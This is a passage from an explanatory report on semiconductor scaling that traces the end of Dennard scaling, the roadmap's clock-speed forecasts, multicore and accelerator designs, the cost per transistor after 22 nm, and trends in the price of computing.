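power = activity × capacitance × voltage² × frequency.

Capacitance determines how much charge it takes to switch the transistor, and activity is the fraction of ticks on which it switches. Suppose every dimension and the voltage shrink by a factor k:

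- Capacitance is proportional to area divided by the thickness of the insulator, so it changes by (1/k²) ÷ (1/k) = 1/k.
- Voltage and current both change by 1/k.
- The switching delay is capacitance × voltage ÷ current, so it changes by 1/k, and the frequency can rise by a factor of k.

Power per transistor is therefore multiplied by (1/k) × (1/k²) × k = 1/k². Each transistor also takes up 1/k² of its former area, so k² times as many fit in the same space. The total power in that space doesn't change.

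For example, a chip might have a billion transistors, run at 3 GHz on 1.2 volts and use 100 watts. In the next generation, dimensions shrink to 0.71 of their previous size, so two billion transistors fit on a chip of the same area. The table shows what happens if the voltage shrinks too, and if it can't. It includes only switching power, with activity held constant.

| Next generation | Voltage | Clock | Power |
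|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage shrinks with the dimensions | 0.85 V | 4.2 GHz | 100 W |
| Voltage stuck, clock rises as before | 1.2 V | 4.2 GHz | 200 W |
| Voltage stuck, clock unchanged | 1.2 V | 3 GHz | 141 W |
| Voltage stuck, power unchanged | 1.2 V | 2.1 GHz | 100 W |

With the voltage stuck, the chip runs too hot even at the same clock speed. The designer has to slow the clock, leave some of the transistors idle or find better cooling. The excess power also compounds, so three generations in the second row would turn 100 watts into 800.

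The industry had never followed Dennard's rule exactly. According to the 2001 roadmap, voltage had been falling to 0.85 times its previous value per generation, when the rule called for 0.7, and clock speeds had been doubling, when the rule allowed a factor of 1.4. With those numbers, the formula gives 2 × 0.7 × 0.85² × 2, or about twice the power per generation for the same area. Katti and colleagues report that processors went from using a few watts in the 1980s to 100 to 200 watts today. By the time voltages stopped falling, processors already needed most of the cooling that an ordinary computer could provide.

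### Why the voltage got stuck

A transistor turns on when the voltage on its gate passes a threshold. Below the threshold, a little current still leaks through because some electrons have enough heat energy to cross the barrier. At room temperature, this leakage rises about tenfold for every 60 millivolts the threshold falls, though in practice the step is often somewhat larger. The 60-millivolt figure depends on temperature, so shrinking the transistor doesn't improve it.

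Engineers would have liked to leave the threshold alone and lower only the supply voltage. But a transistor's speed depends on how far the supply exceeds the threshold, so the two have to come down together. Kahng's slides show where the 2001 roadmap expected this to lead for fast processors:

| | 2001 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Supply voltage | 1.2 V | 0.4 V |
| Threshold voltage | 0.19 V | 0.003 V |
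| Current when on, per micrometre of width | 926 µA | 1,507 µA |
| Current when off, per micrometre of width | 0.01 µA | 10 µA |

Leakage rises a thousandfold as the threshold voltage falls by 187 millivolts. That is a factor of ten for every 62 millivolts, almost exactly the physical limit. In 2001 an open transistor carried over 90,000 times as much current as a closed one, but by 2016 it would have carried only 150 times as much. A billion closed transistors, each a tenth of a micrometre wide, would have leaked about 1 watt in total in 2001 and 400 watts in 2016, in addition to the power the chip used for calculation.

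The roadmap called for fast, leaky transistors only where a delay would hold up the entire processor, and slower ones with higher thresholds everywhere else. Chipmakers did mix transistor types, but they also stopped lowering the threshold, and the supply voltage stayed within a few tenths of a volt of 1 V. *Power Challenges May End the Multicore Era* (Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues, 2013) dates the end of Dennard scaling to the 90 nm generation, which reached production around 2004. The insulator under the gate had also become too thin to shrink further without leaking.

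Gate lengths shrank more slowly than projected for related reasons, since transistors with very short gates leak more. The 2001 roadmap showed the gates of fast processors shrinking to 18 nm in 2010, 13 nm in 2013 and 9 nm in 2016, and the ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2007) repeats those figures. According to Allan (2010), in *ITRS techn trends to 2015*, the next full edition held the length flat for two years. Allan expected other changes to the process to keep speed and power on target. *Moore's Law and Dennard Scaling*, a lecture by the computer scientist William Gropp, compares several editions and shows the projected dates slipping by three years and then by five. A worked question in the lecture uses a length of 18.4 nm for 2014, which is about the 2007 edition's figure for 2010.

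### Six years of revisions

The roadmap raised its clock projections before lowering them. The ITRS's *System Drivers* (2005) reduced the shortest allowed clock cycle from 16 inverter delays to 12, which makes the clock a third faster for the same transistors. It still projected that clock speeds would rise with transistor speed, at about 17% a year. A technical report that Gropp reproduces describes a 3 GHz ceiling as obvious from 2004 on, yet the roadmap's 2006 tables projected clock speeds of 20 GHz by 2012.

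In 2007 the design group added a limit on a chip's total power, restarted the clock-speed projection at 4.7 GHz, and cut its growth rate to 8% a year. Kahng, in *The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap*, gives the limit as 130 watts, although the 2007 edition mentions about 120 watts in one place and a maximum of 200 in another. The 2011 and 2012 editions cut the growth rate again, to about 4%.

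Forecasters would have done better with an older, more conservative projection. Kahng's slides include a scenario from the 2000 update, labelled "w/o Innovation", in which clock speeds rise only in proportion to the reduction in gate length. Speeds double every four years until 2005 and every six years after that. The table compares this scenario with the later editions. Its figures for the scenario and the 2007 edition are calculated from their starting points and growth rates.

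| Year | 2000 scenario "without innovation" | 2001 edition | 2007 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 2.1 GHz | 6.7 GHz | 4.7 GHz |
| 2010 | 3.0 GHz | 11.5 GHz | 5.9 GHz |
| 2013 | 4.3 GHz | 19.3 GHz | 7.5 GHz |
| 2016 | 6.1 GHz | 28.8 GHz | 9.4 GHz |

The scenario's clock speeds for 2010 and 2013 were close to those of processors on sale in those years. This was partly luck, because the scenario started too low and kept rising after actual speeds had levelled off. It projected only 1.7 GHz for 2005, when processors already ran at over 3 GHz.

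### Were the clock speeds targets or predictions?

Sebastian Nickel, who reviewed this history for AI forecasters, found that the industry had known about the underlying problem for decades. Dennard warned in his 1974 paper that leakage below the threshold voltage "does not scale as desired". In 1995 Dennard, Bijan Davari and Ghavam Shahidi devoted a section of another paper to the threshold voltage. They expected it to cause relatively little trouble until 2004, which was about right. Jan Rabaey wrote in both the 1995 and 2003 editions of his standard textbook that no new technology was in sight to solve the power problem, although there had been one for earlier kinds of circuit.

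Nickel was puzzled that the roadmap's list of reasons for slower clocks didn't include a limit on total power until 2007. The 2001 list has three reasons, all about the length of a step.

The omission of heat from the 2001 list looks less strange given that the same chapter includes a warning about overheating a few paragraphs later, with processors projected to be more than 20 times over their power limits by 2016. The 2005 edition adds to the list that affordable packages can't cool processors with very short steps. It also cuts the projected excess from over 20 times to nearly 4. Much of that improvement seems to come from greater optimism about cooling, since the estimate of how much heat a package could remove rose from 50 to 200 watts per square centimetre.

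So the design group knew that processors could not run at its projected clock speeds within its power limits without a change in how they worked. It published both sets of figures and named power management as one of the most daunting challenges, but that warning was not in the clock table.

Nickel wrote to several people in the industry to ask whether the earlier tables had been failed predictions or ambitious targets that nobody wanted to give up until missing them was inevitable. Most replied about the physics. Only Dennard addressed the question, and he declined to comment on "wishful thinking vs hard facts". He wrote that predicting the future was difficult and that betting against Moore's law had often been a losing game. Nickel concluded that a sensible bet depends on the possible gains and losses as well as the odds. A supplier that prepares for fast progress that doesn't come has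 wasted some research money, but one that wrongly prepares for slow progress may lose its customers. It can therefore be rational to plan for a clock speed that processors probably won't reach.

The 8% growth in clock speed projected in the 2007 edition was plainly a target. Kahng, who co-chaired the design group, wrote in 2013 that actual clocks were "already visibly flattening" when the group settled on that figure. The group considered a model with no growth but rejected it, fearing that it would stall improvements in transistors and circuits that other products needed. To stay within the power limit at 8%, the group had to assume that the share of the chip switching at any moment would fall by 5% a year, an assumption Kahng calls "magic".

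The 2001 figures are harder to classify. The group had just abandoned the old doubling per generation on technical grounds, which suggests it was trying to be realistic. But it based the new rate on a transistor target, and according to the same chapter, the transistor group had treated past clock trends as requirements for future transistors, so the two groups were partly taking their numbers from each other.

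According to the technical report in Gropp's lecture, the roadmap's projections from before 2007 described the basic transistors correctly. Their only fault was not allowing for the limits on chip design, which would reduce the clock speed of real processors by roughly a factor of ten. This fits the calculation behind the 28.8 GHz figure, which covers how fast a transistor can switch but not whether a chip full of them would overheat. However, this explanation may be too favourable to the roadmap, because the transistors were also falling behind schedule. The device group kept its target of 17% a year in the 2007 edition. According to Kahng, the slower clock projections then allowed the group to lower its target to 13%, and while preparing the 2009 to 2011 editions it found that even 13% would cause too much leakage.

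### More cores

When clock speeds stalled, designers used the additional transistors to put several processors, or cores, on one chip. The roadmap's 2001 edition had already projected that the number of cores would double with each generation from 130 nm on. In its example of how this saves power, two cores running at half the frequency and half the voltage replace one. Each uses ½ × (½)² = ⅛ of the original core's power, so the pair does the same work with a quarter of the power.

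The example depends on halving the voltage, which leakage made difficult. If the voltage can fall by only 20%, the pair uses 64% of the original power, and if it can't fall at all, the pair saves no power.

Adding cores could also get more performance from the same chip area than designing a more complex core. Under a rule of thumb called Pollack's rule, a new and more complex core takes two to three times the area of the old one but runs only 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. Two copies of the old core in the same space can do twice the work of one, if the program can use both.

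Many programs can't make full use of multiple cores. If 5% of a program has to run one step after another, adding cores can't make it more than 20 times as fast, because that 5% takes as long as before. This limit is called Amdahl's law. A faster clock had sped up existing programs without changes, but programmers had to write software specifically to use many cores.

### Accelerators and neural networks

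The design group for the 2001 roadmap also expected processors to include more specialised circuits, or "helper engines", for graphics, encryption and similar jobs. This prediction was much more accurate than the roadmap's clock speeds. A general-purpose core spends much of its energy fetching instructions, decoding them and scheduling them, and a circuit wired for one task avoids most of that work. The group estimated that such circuits did up to 10,000 times as many operations for the same energy.

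Accelerators such as GPUs apply the same idea to large blocks of arithmetic, using thousands of simple units that perform the same operation at once at a moderate clock speed. They suit neural networks very well. In a typical layer, every output is a sum of inputs, each multiplied by its own weight. A layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs needs 100 million multiplications, none of which has to wait for another. Adding the products in pairs then takes only 14 rounds. The calculation involves few decisions, so the chip can omit most of the control circuitry in an ordinary core. The numbers can also be stored in fewer bits, which makes each arithmetic unit smaller and reduces the energy it uses.

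A program modelled on the brain would probably also be parallel. Neurons produce at most about a thousand pulses a second, a few million times slower than a 3 GHz clock, and the brain makes up for this by having so many of them. Faster clocks would have been convenient for such a program but were not essential.

### The dark-silicon forecast

Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues estimated how far additional cores could make up for the stalled clock speeds. They started with a four-core 45 nm Intel processor from 2008 and projected it five generations ahead to 8 nm, which they expected in 2018. They kept the cores' total area at 111 square millimetres and their power budget at 125 watts throughout.

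The researchers used two forecasts for the transistors. The roadmap's 2010 update implied that clocks could rise by 31% per generation while the power of a given core fell by 35%. A more cautious forecast by the engineer Shekhar Borkar had clocks rising by 6% and power falling by 23%. The researchers used data from 20 existing Intel and AMD processors to find the best speed a core could reach for a given area and power. They then searched hundreds of possible chips, some organised like ordinary processors and some like GPUs, for the one that ran each of 12 parallel programs fastest.

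Five generations make room for 32 times as many copies of the 2008 core. At 8 nm each copy would use 12% of its original power on the roadmap's figures and 22% on Borkar's. A chip full of them would therefore need about four or seven times its power budget. Designers could choose slower cores that used less power, or leave part of the chip switched off, which is what "dark silicon" means. (The roadmap's design group had drawn a similar picture in 2001 for chips in portable devices, with only 2% to 6% of the logic able to run at once by about 2012.)

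After ten years, the best chips ran the programs 7.9 times as fast on the roadmap's figures and 3.7 times as fast on Borkar's. Doubling the speed with every generation would have made them 32 times as fast. At 8 nm, more than half of the area for cores was dark even on the roadmap's figures. But the programs themselves limited the speedup more than power did. The best all-round processor-type design had 442 cores, but 35 were enough for 90% of its speedup. Even with the power budget raised to 500 watts, eight of the 12 programs gained no more than tenfold.

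Ordinary processors developed roughly as the study suggested. Katti and colleagues describe single-core speed as essentially flat since 2010 and put recent core counts at 16, 32 or more, close to the point where the study's 12 programs stopped benefiting from extra cores. Server chips have well over 100 cores, but they can give each core a different customer's work. These figures don't directly test the predicted speedups, because core counts don't measure how fast the 12 programs run.

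Manufacturers filled the spare area on each chip with memory and with specialised circuits that work only some of the time, rather than leaving half the chip blank. There was also less area to fill than the study assumed. When the roadmap's design group checked its models against real products for the 2013 edition, it found that transistor density had been rising by only about 1.6 times per generation. *The ITRS MPU and SOC System Drivers* traces this shortfall back to 2008. Over five generations, that rate gives about 10 times as many transistors, instead of the 32 times that doubling each generation would give.

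AI accelerators exceeded the forecast partly because neural networks are more than 99% parallel, and the study predicted that such programs would keep benefiting from additional cores. That alone wouldn't have been enough, because even programs that were 99% parallel were projected to speed up only about 15-fold at 125 watts, based on the roadmap's figures.

The other solution was to abandon the power budget. Nvidia's H100 uses 700 watts on a chip of 814 square millimetres, or 0.86 watts per square millimetre. The study's figure was 1.13, but the comparison is rough because the study counted only the area of the cores. Nvidia also added units for multiplying blocks of short numbers, which the study's general-purpose cores didn't have. A limit of 125 watts made sense for a fan-cooled desktop computer, but the owner of a data centre can install liquid cooling if the extra computing earns enough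 to pay for it.

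## Did transistors keep getting cheaper after 22 nanometres?

Stalled clock speeds matter less to a buyer if transistors keep getting cheaper, because the same money then buys more of them. Moore's 1965 paper was about this cost, which kept falling for almost fifty years. After 22 nm, the trend differed between companies. Intel, which made its own processors in huge numbers, reported cheaper transistors at 14 nm. Many companies that hired a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs, said their cost per transistor had almost stopped falling. At the newest processes, it may even be rising.

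### Wafers, chips and transistors

A factory's costs depend mostly on how many wafers it processes and how many steps each one needs. The number of transistors on the wafer hardly matters, so

cost per transistor = wafer cost / (good chips per wafer × transistors per chip),

where "good" chips are the ones that work. The table starts with an invented process and compares three possible successors. Each successor packs transistors 1.8 times as densely on a chip of the same size.

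| | Wafer cost | Good chips | Transistors per chip | Cost per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old process | $10,000 | 400 | 10 billion | $2.50 |
| Wafer cost rises 1.5 times | $15,000 | 400 | 18 billion | $2.08 |
| Wafer cost rises 1.8 times | $18,000 | 400 | 18 billion | $2.50 |
| Wafer cost rises 1.5 times, more chips fail | $15,000 | 333 | 18 billion | $2.50 |

If the wafer costs 1.5 times as much, transistors get 17% cheaper, or 9% a year with a new process every two years. That saving disappears if the wafer's cost rises as fast as density, or if the new process yields one-sixth fewer good chips.

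The industry had been used to much faster declines. Gargini, in *The 2002 International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS)*, put the historical fall in cost per function at 25% to 30% a year. The economist Kenneth Flamm (2021), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, derived a similar range by assuming that a square centimetre of processed wafer always costs the same and that each generation halves the area of a transistor. The cost per transistor then halves with each generation, which is a fall of 21% a year with a new generation every three years and 29% with one every two. Holt (2016), who ran manufacturing at Intel, reported in *Moore's Law* that the price per transistor fell 60,000-fold, or about 22% a year, between the company's first microprocessor, of 1971, and a 14 nm processor.

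The cost per square centimetre of wafer stayed nearly flat for so long partly because factories occasionally moved to larger wafers. Each new process needed more steps and more expensive machines, but the larger wafers brought the cost back down. In 2005 Intel expected 450 mm wafers to bring the next drop at 22 nm, but they never arrived, and the cost kept rising. The table shows Flamm's reading of a graph that Intel published in 2015, with the first three columns of figures set to 1 at 130 nm.

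| Year | Intel process | Wafer cost per area | Area per transistor | Cost per transistor | Yearly change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 130 nm | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 2004 | 90 nm | 1.09 | 0.62 | 0.68 | −18% |
| 2006 | 65 nm | 1.24 | 0.38 | 0.47 | −16% |
| 2008 | 45 nm | 1.43 | 0.24 | 0.34 | −15% |
| 2010 | 32 nm | 1.64 | 0.15 | 0.24 | −16% |
| 2012 | 22 nm | 1.93 | 0.09 | 0.18 | −14% |
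| 2014 | 14 nm | 2.49 | 0.04 | 0.11 | −22% |

By Intel's own figures, its costs were falling more slowly than the roadmap's historical rate well before 22 nm. Flamm suspected that Intel had drawn a trend instead of averaging real products, because area per transistor in those figures shrinks by exactly 38% at every step down to 22 nm.

Intel's next process, 10 nm, fitted 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area but took about five years to arrive instead of two. If the wafer cost rose by 29%, as it had at 14 nm, each transistor cost about half as much, a fall of 14% a year over the five years.

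### The dispute over 28 nm

In March 2014 MonolithIC 3D, a company that develops stacked chips, announced that Moore's law had stopped at 28 nm, the foundries' last generation before 20 nm. The company argued that manufacturers could still double the number of transistors on a chip, but no longer at a lower cost per transistor. Sekar (2016) repeated the claim on the company's blog in *Moore's Law did indeed stop at 28nm*, citing a cost table from the consultancy IBS as confirmation.

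Flamm names Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom among the foundry customers that publicly said their manufacturing costs were falling more slowly or had stopped falling. Nvidia and AMD skipped the 20 nm generation for their graphics chips and stayed at 28 nm for five years, until 2016. Samsung's director of foundry marketing also said in 2015 that a transistor cost more at 14 nm than before and that the increases would continue.

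Greg Yeric of the chip designer ARM was sceptical of the charts showing rising costs. According to *Moore's Law at 50* (McLellan, 2016), he traced them all to a single IBS report, which was based on a model. Foundries publish no price lists, so there was little to check the model against. Yeric added that people who predict the end of Moore's law tend to rely on early data from a new process and underestimate how much it improves in volume production.

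Intel denied that costs had stopped falling. Holt conceded that wafer costs were rising at an accelerating rate but wrote that unusually large gains in density had made up for it. HotHardware's *Intel Details Cannonlake's Advanced 10nm FinFET Node* reports that another Intel executive, Stacy Smith, said in 2017 that cost per transistor was falling slightly faster than it had historically. But Smith was promoting the 10 nm process, which went on to run years late.

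Much of this disagreement is about which costs to count. Flamm points out that the charts showing rising costs probably include the cost of designing a chip and making its masks, while a manufacturer's own figures leave these out. A Gartner study that Flamm cites put the design cost of an advanced chip at $170 million for the 28 nm generation and $270 million for 14 nm. That $270 million comes to $2.70 per chip when spread over 100 million phone chips, but $900 per chip when spread over 300,000 specialised chips. Yeric's own estimates for those two volumes showed the cost per transistor still falling for the phone chip and much flatter for the specialised one.

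A better source later supported the 28 nm claim. Or-Bach, who heads MonolithIC 3D, reports that Milind Shah of Google told a 2023 engineering conference that transistor cost had stalled at 28 nm and "remains flat gen over gen". Google buys advanced chips in large numbers, so its staff should know. However, Or-Bach's company made the original prediction and sells an alternative to shrinking transistors.

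It seems unlikely that costs stopped falling for everyone at one generation. The slowdown had also begun earlier. Byrne, Kovak and Michaels's quality-adjusted price index for foundry wafers fell 16% in 2005 but only 8% in 2010, when their data end. After 28 nm, though, hardly anyone outside Intel was reporting declines close to the old 25% to 30% a year, and a forecaster who assumed that rate would have been badly wrong.

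### Logic, SRAM and DRAM

A processor also contains a lot of on-chip memory, SRAM, which has shrunk less than the logic. An SRAM cell, which usually uses six transistors to store one bit, took up 0.059 square micrometres in Intel's 14 nm process in 2014 and 0.0175 in TSMC's 2 nm process, N2, in 2025. SRAM therefore became 3.4 times as dense, while the densest logic became more than eight times as dense.

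SRAM cells stopped shrinking at 5 nm, as Or-Bach writes, at about 0.021 square micrometres, but N2 has since made them 17% smaller. A reduction this small rarely offsets the higher price of a newer wafer. An SRAM cell on N2 is cheaper than a 0.021-square-micrometre cell on an older process only if the N2 wafer costs less than 1.2 times as much.

DRAM comes on separate chips and stores each bit as charge in a tiny capacitor. The capacitor must stay big enough to hold a readable charge however small the transistor beside it becomes, and this difficulty has affected prices. By the Bank of Korea's export index, DRAM prices fell 38% a year from 2005 to 2011 and then, as Flamm reports, barely moved until 2016. Since then, AI has created a shortage. *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (Bajarin, 2026) describes the supply of the fast stacked DRAM used beside AI chips as essentially sold out into 2028.

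These differences affect the cost of a brain-scale machine, because a program modelled on the brain may need a lot of memory relative to its speed. Even if arithmetic units keep getting cheaper, the memory that supplies their data may not.

### From 14 nm to the 2 nm class

The next table lists the maximum logic density of each process. Its Intel densities down to 10 nm come from slides by Mistry (2017), and the densities for the newest processes are estimates. Whole chips are less dense. Ivy Bridge, for example, reached little more than half the density that Intel's 22 nm process allowed.

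| Process | Production | Gate pitch | Tightest wire pitch | Million transistors per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 22 nm | 2011 | 90 nm | 80 nm | 15.3 |
| Intel 14 nm | 2014 | 70 nm | 52 nm | 37.5 |
| Intel 10 nm | 2018 | 54 nm | 36 nm | 100.8 |
| Samsung SF2 | 2025 | 50 nm | 28 nm | 231 |
| Intel 18A | 2025 | 50 nm | 32–36 nm | 238 |
| TSMC N2 | 2025 | 48 nm | 26 nm | 313 |

Transistor density has risen far more than the pitches alone would allow. Logic is built from standard blocks called cells, and from 14 nm to 10 nm Intel cut their height from 399 to 272 nm and the distance between gates from 70 to 54 nm. Together these changes fit 1.9 times as many transistors into the same area. Layout changes increased density by a further factor of 1.4. Intel removed one of the two dummy gates that separated neighbouring cells and put the gate's electrical contact directly on top of the transistor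 instead of off to one side.

The spacing of Intel's tightest wires has hardly changed since then, yet its transistor density has more than doubled. This is partly because 18A delivers power through wires on the back of the chip, which frees space on the front for signals. Closer wires also don't guarantee higher density. *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* (James, 2026) reports on a laboratory's dissection of a Huawei phone chip. The chip's wires are 32.5 nm apart, closer than Intel's, but it has 38% fewer transistors per unit of area.

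All three 2 nm-class processes also replace the FinFET with a gate-all-around transistor. Its channel is a stack of thin horizontal sheets, and the gate surrounds each sheet completely, so less current leaks when the transistor is off.

These processes are now in commercial use. TechInsights' *Intel 18A vs Samsung SF2 vs TSMC N2* (2026) describes N2 as in high-volume production and puts the share of working chips on Samsung's process at only 50% to 60%. The first products are for phones and laptops, not AI data centres, but demand is strong. Wang's *TSMC says 2nm has four times as many tape-outs as 3nm* (2026) reports that customers have sent TSMC four times as many finished designs for N2 as they had for 3 nm at the same stage.

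TSMC's next process, A16, also moves the power wires to the back of the chip. Android Central's *Forget 2nm* cites reports that production would start in the fourth quarter of 2026. Intel's 14A, the successor to 18A, may take much longer, according to an industry analyst's pessimistic forecast reported by Chang (2026) in *TSMC's 2nm lead widens, Intel 14A slips beyond 2030*.

### What a wafer costs now

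TSMC's newest processes bring small gains in density. Tom's Hardware gives TSMC's figures for a typical chip, which is half logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analogue circuits. N2 is 1.15 times as dense as the 3 nm process N3E, and A16 is only 1.07 to 1.10 times as dense as an improved version of N2. With gains this small, even a modest rise in the wafer price stops the cost per transistor from falling.

TSMC doesn't publish its wafer prices, and reports of them conflict. One TrendForce article lists a 3 nm wafer at about $20,000 and a 2 nm wafer at more than $30,000. Another cites supply-chain sources who put 3 nm at $25,000 to $27,000 and 2 nm at about $30,000. *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers*, from Tom's Hardware, repeats a Taiwanese newspaper's rumour about the A16 process. If the share of good chips stays the same, the change in price per transistor is the change in wafer price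 divided by the change in transistor density.

| Step | Wafer price | Density | Price per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm to N2, smaller price rise | $25,000–27,000 to $30,000 | × 1.15 | −3% to +4% |
| 3 nm to N2, larger price rise | $20,000 to $30,000 | × 1.15 | +30% |
| N2 to A16, rumoured price | $30,000 to $45,000 | × 1.07–1.10 | +36% to +40% |

None of these steps makes transistors noticeably cheaper. The A16 rumour deserves little weight, but even without it the best case is flat.

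These prices include TSMC's profit. Bajarin, an analyst who sells the full version of this research, tried to model the manufacturing cost alone for a large AI chip. The resulting estimates are about $5.40 per billion transistors on TSMC's 5 nm process and roughly $11 on A16, where anything from the high single digits to the low teens is plausible. Bajarin is more confident of the direction than of the amounts, and thinks the cost was roughly flat for several generations before rising.

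Part of the increase comes from the cost of building factories. Bajarin estimates that enough capacity for 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion at 5 nm and costs $28 to $30 billion at N2 and A16. A factory running at full capacity for five years makes three million wafers, so building it adds about $5,300 to the cost of each wafer at 5 nm and $9,300 to $10,000 at N2 and A16. Manufacturers could reuse 60% to 70% of their equipment at the last big transition, but gate-all-around transistors and power wires on the back of the chip make much more of it obsolete.

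Scarcity is now raising prices on older processes as well. In June 2026, TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026) reported that TSMC couldn't meet demand for 3 nm wafers even at 160,000 to 175,000 a month. Sohail (2026), in *TSMC Plans To Raise Semiconductor Prices By 10% In 2027*, writes that TSMC's next price increases will include its mature processes. By November, TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) was reporting notices of larger increases from early 2027. A transistor made on an unchanged process may therefore cost more in 2027 than in 2026.

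For AI hardware, though, the cost of making transistors is a small part of the price. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion of them, made on a process from the 5 nm family. At $5.40 per billion, they cost $432 to make, while each GPU accounts for about $25,000 of the price of a $200,000 eight-GPU board. Doubling the transistor cost would add less than 2% to the price. Changes in memory costs, packaging costs or Nvidia's profit could affect the price much more.

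### When was shrinking supposed to stop?

The last ITRS, dated 2015, projected that transistors would stop shrinking in 2021. TSMC introduced smaller ones in 2022 and 2025, so the projection was strictly wrong, but it was closer than the newer process names suggest. Gates were about 51 nm apart on the leading chips of 2020 and are still 48 nm apart on TSMC's N2 process.

In 2016, according to an article that Flamm quotes, Holt predicted that Intel would have to adopt an entirely new kind of chip technology within four or five years, perhaps one that uses electron tunnelling or magnetism. Ten years later, Intel's most advanced process still uses silicon transistors.

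IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2021) postponed the expected end of transistor shrinking to the mid to late 2020s and predicted that manufacturers would then stack transistors. Its outlook was especially confident because progress had just beaten the roadmap's earlier forecast. The tightest wires of 2020 had a pitch of 30 nm, compared with the 34 to 36 nm expected. The resulting half-pitch of 15 nm reduces the two-year delay calculated from the previous edition to about a year.

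The IRDS editors then forecast five more years of "aggressive pitch scaling". For 2025 they projected gates 45 nm apart and wires 20 nm apart, but in TSMC's N2 process the spacings are 48 nm and 26 nm. The 48 nm gate pitch matches their projection for 2022. Dimensions seem to be levelling off in the 2020s, as the IRDS projected, but sooner and at a larger size. No manufacturer has yet mass-produced stacked logic transistors of the kind it projected.

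The same editors expected Moore's law to hold for another ten years, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang says it is already over. They disagree partly because they use different measures. Huang's complaint is mainly that customers can no longer count on getting twice the performance for the same price every couple of years. The usual reply is that transistor density has kept doubling about every 2.5 years.

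That reply was right until about 2018. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2017 + ISSCC 2018* reports a nearly sevenfold increase in Intel's transistor density over the seven years to its 10 nm process, a doubling every 2.5 years. Over the next seven years, from Intel's 10 nm to TSMC's N2, density rose 3.1-fold, a doubling every 4.3 years. Intel's own density doubled only every 5.7 years over that period. Density grew a little faster in finished chips. Nvidia's GPUs went from 25 million transistors per square millimetre in 2016 to 98 million in 2022, doubling about every three years. Huang has an obvious interest in explaining why his products cost so much, but the evidence mostly supports him on cost per transistor, though "slowed" describes density more accurately than "finished".

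### Chiplets and stacking

Manufacturers can also add transistors without shrinking them, most simply by using more silicon. A lithography machine can print a chip of at most about 860 square millimetres in one exposure, and large GPUs had nearly reached that limit. Nvidia's Blackwell, the GPU in the GB200 rack, therefore joins two large chips so closely that software can treat them as one. It has 208 billion transistors, compared with 80 billion in the H100, and is made on a refined version of the same process. Most of the extra transistors came from doubling the silicon, so the design did little to make each transistor cheaper.

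Dividing a design into several smaller chips, called chiplets, can save money because a single defect then ruins less silicon. If defects fall at random, the share of chips without one is

yield = e^(−area × defects per unit area).

With one defect per ten square centimetres, 45% of 800 mm² chips work, compared with 82% of 200 mm² chips. To get 800 mm² of working silicon, a factory must process about 1,780 mm² as 800 mm² chips but only 980 mm² as 200 mm² chiplets. The real saving is smaller, because designers include spare circuits so that a large chip can work despite a few defects, and joining the chiplets costs money.

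Joining chiplets was once too expensive for most products. One method mounts them on an interposer, an extra slab of silicon that carries the wires between them. Holt wrote in 2016 that the interposer's cost had kept most manufacturers from using it. Intel's cheaper alternative put a small silicon bridge under the edges where two chips meet. Chiplets also let a designer make each part on the process that suits it. SRAM and analogue circuits gain little from N2, so they can stay on a cheaper wafer.

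Stacking layers of silicon has worked best for flash memory, where SemiAnalysis still considers it the cheapest way to add capacity. A flash maker deposits many layers and then cuts holes through all of them at once, so one expensive patterning step creates memory cells on every level. But each layer of logic needs its own patterns, so two layers cost roughly twice as much as one, plus the cost of bonding them. The heat from both layers also has to escape through the same area.

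Bajarin notes that memory chips which look fine individually can also give a poor yield once stacked, because one bad layer wastes the good chips in the stack. If each layer has a 99% chance of surviving, a stack of twelve works 89% of the time and a stack of sixteen 85%.

The better argument for stacking is speed. Factories make logic and DRAM by different methods on separate wafers, so data has to travel between chips, and AI processors often sit idle until it arrives. AMD already bonds extra SRAM directly onto some of its processors to shorten the distance. In *AI+HW 2035*, Chen, Cong and colleagues (2026) want to go much further and build computing and memory together in dense layers. They hope that this, along with better software and new chip designs, will make AI 1,000 times as energy-efficient within ten years, but their research goal does not cover the price of a transistor.

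## How fast has the price of computing fallen?

For about two decades, the peak speed that a dollar buys in data-centre chips has doubled roughly every two years, which matches Moore's 1975 rate. Other estimates differ. Around the turn of the century, Moravec and Kurzweil were extrapolating a doubling every year, while an estimate from 2017 implied one every three to five years. The rate depends on which machines and years are included, and on how many bits are in the numbers the machines multiply.

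### Measurements from before 2025

The longest record of computing prices is *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, by the economist Nordhaus (2007). It compares about 250 ways of calculating, from a clerk with a pencil to the desktop computers of 2006. Its unit of computing power is roughly the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiplies them in 80. The price of a computation hardly fell until about 1944, but by 2006 it was lower than in 1850 by a factor of seven trillion.

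The pace varied a great deal after 1944. Computing power per dollar doubled every 1.5 years in the decade from 1945, every 3.2 years from 1975 to 1985, and every 11 months in the decade after that. Nordhaus could neither explain the slow stretch nor date it exactly. (He gives logarithmic rates, so his 64% a year after 1980 is 90% in ordinary terms.)

In *Power and Presence* (1998), Moravec plotted 150 computers built between 1900 and 1997 and saw the doubling time shrink from two years to 18 months in the 1980s and then to one year. Kurzweil drew a similar upward-bending curve, and in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004) he described price-performance as "now roughly doubling every year". Nordhaus took much of his original data from Moravec, so the early curves support each other less than they seem to. Moravec and Kurzweil were also writing during the fastest stretch in Nordhaus's record.

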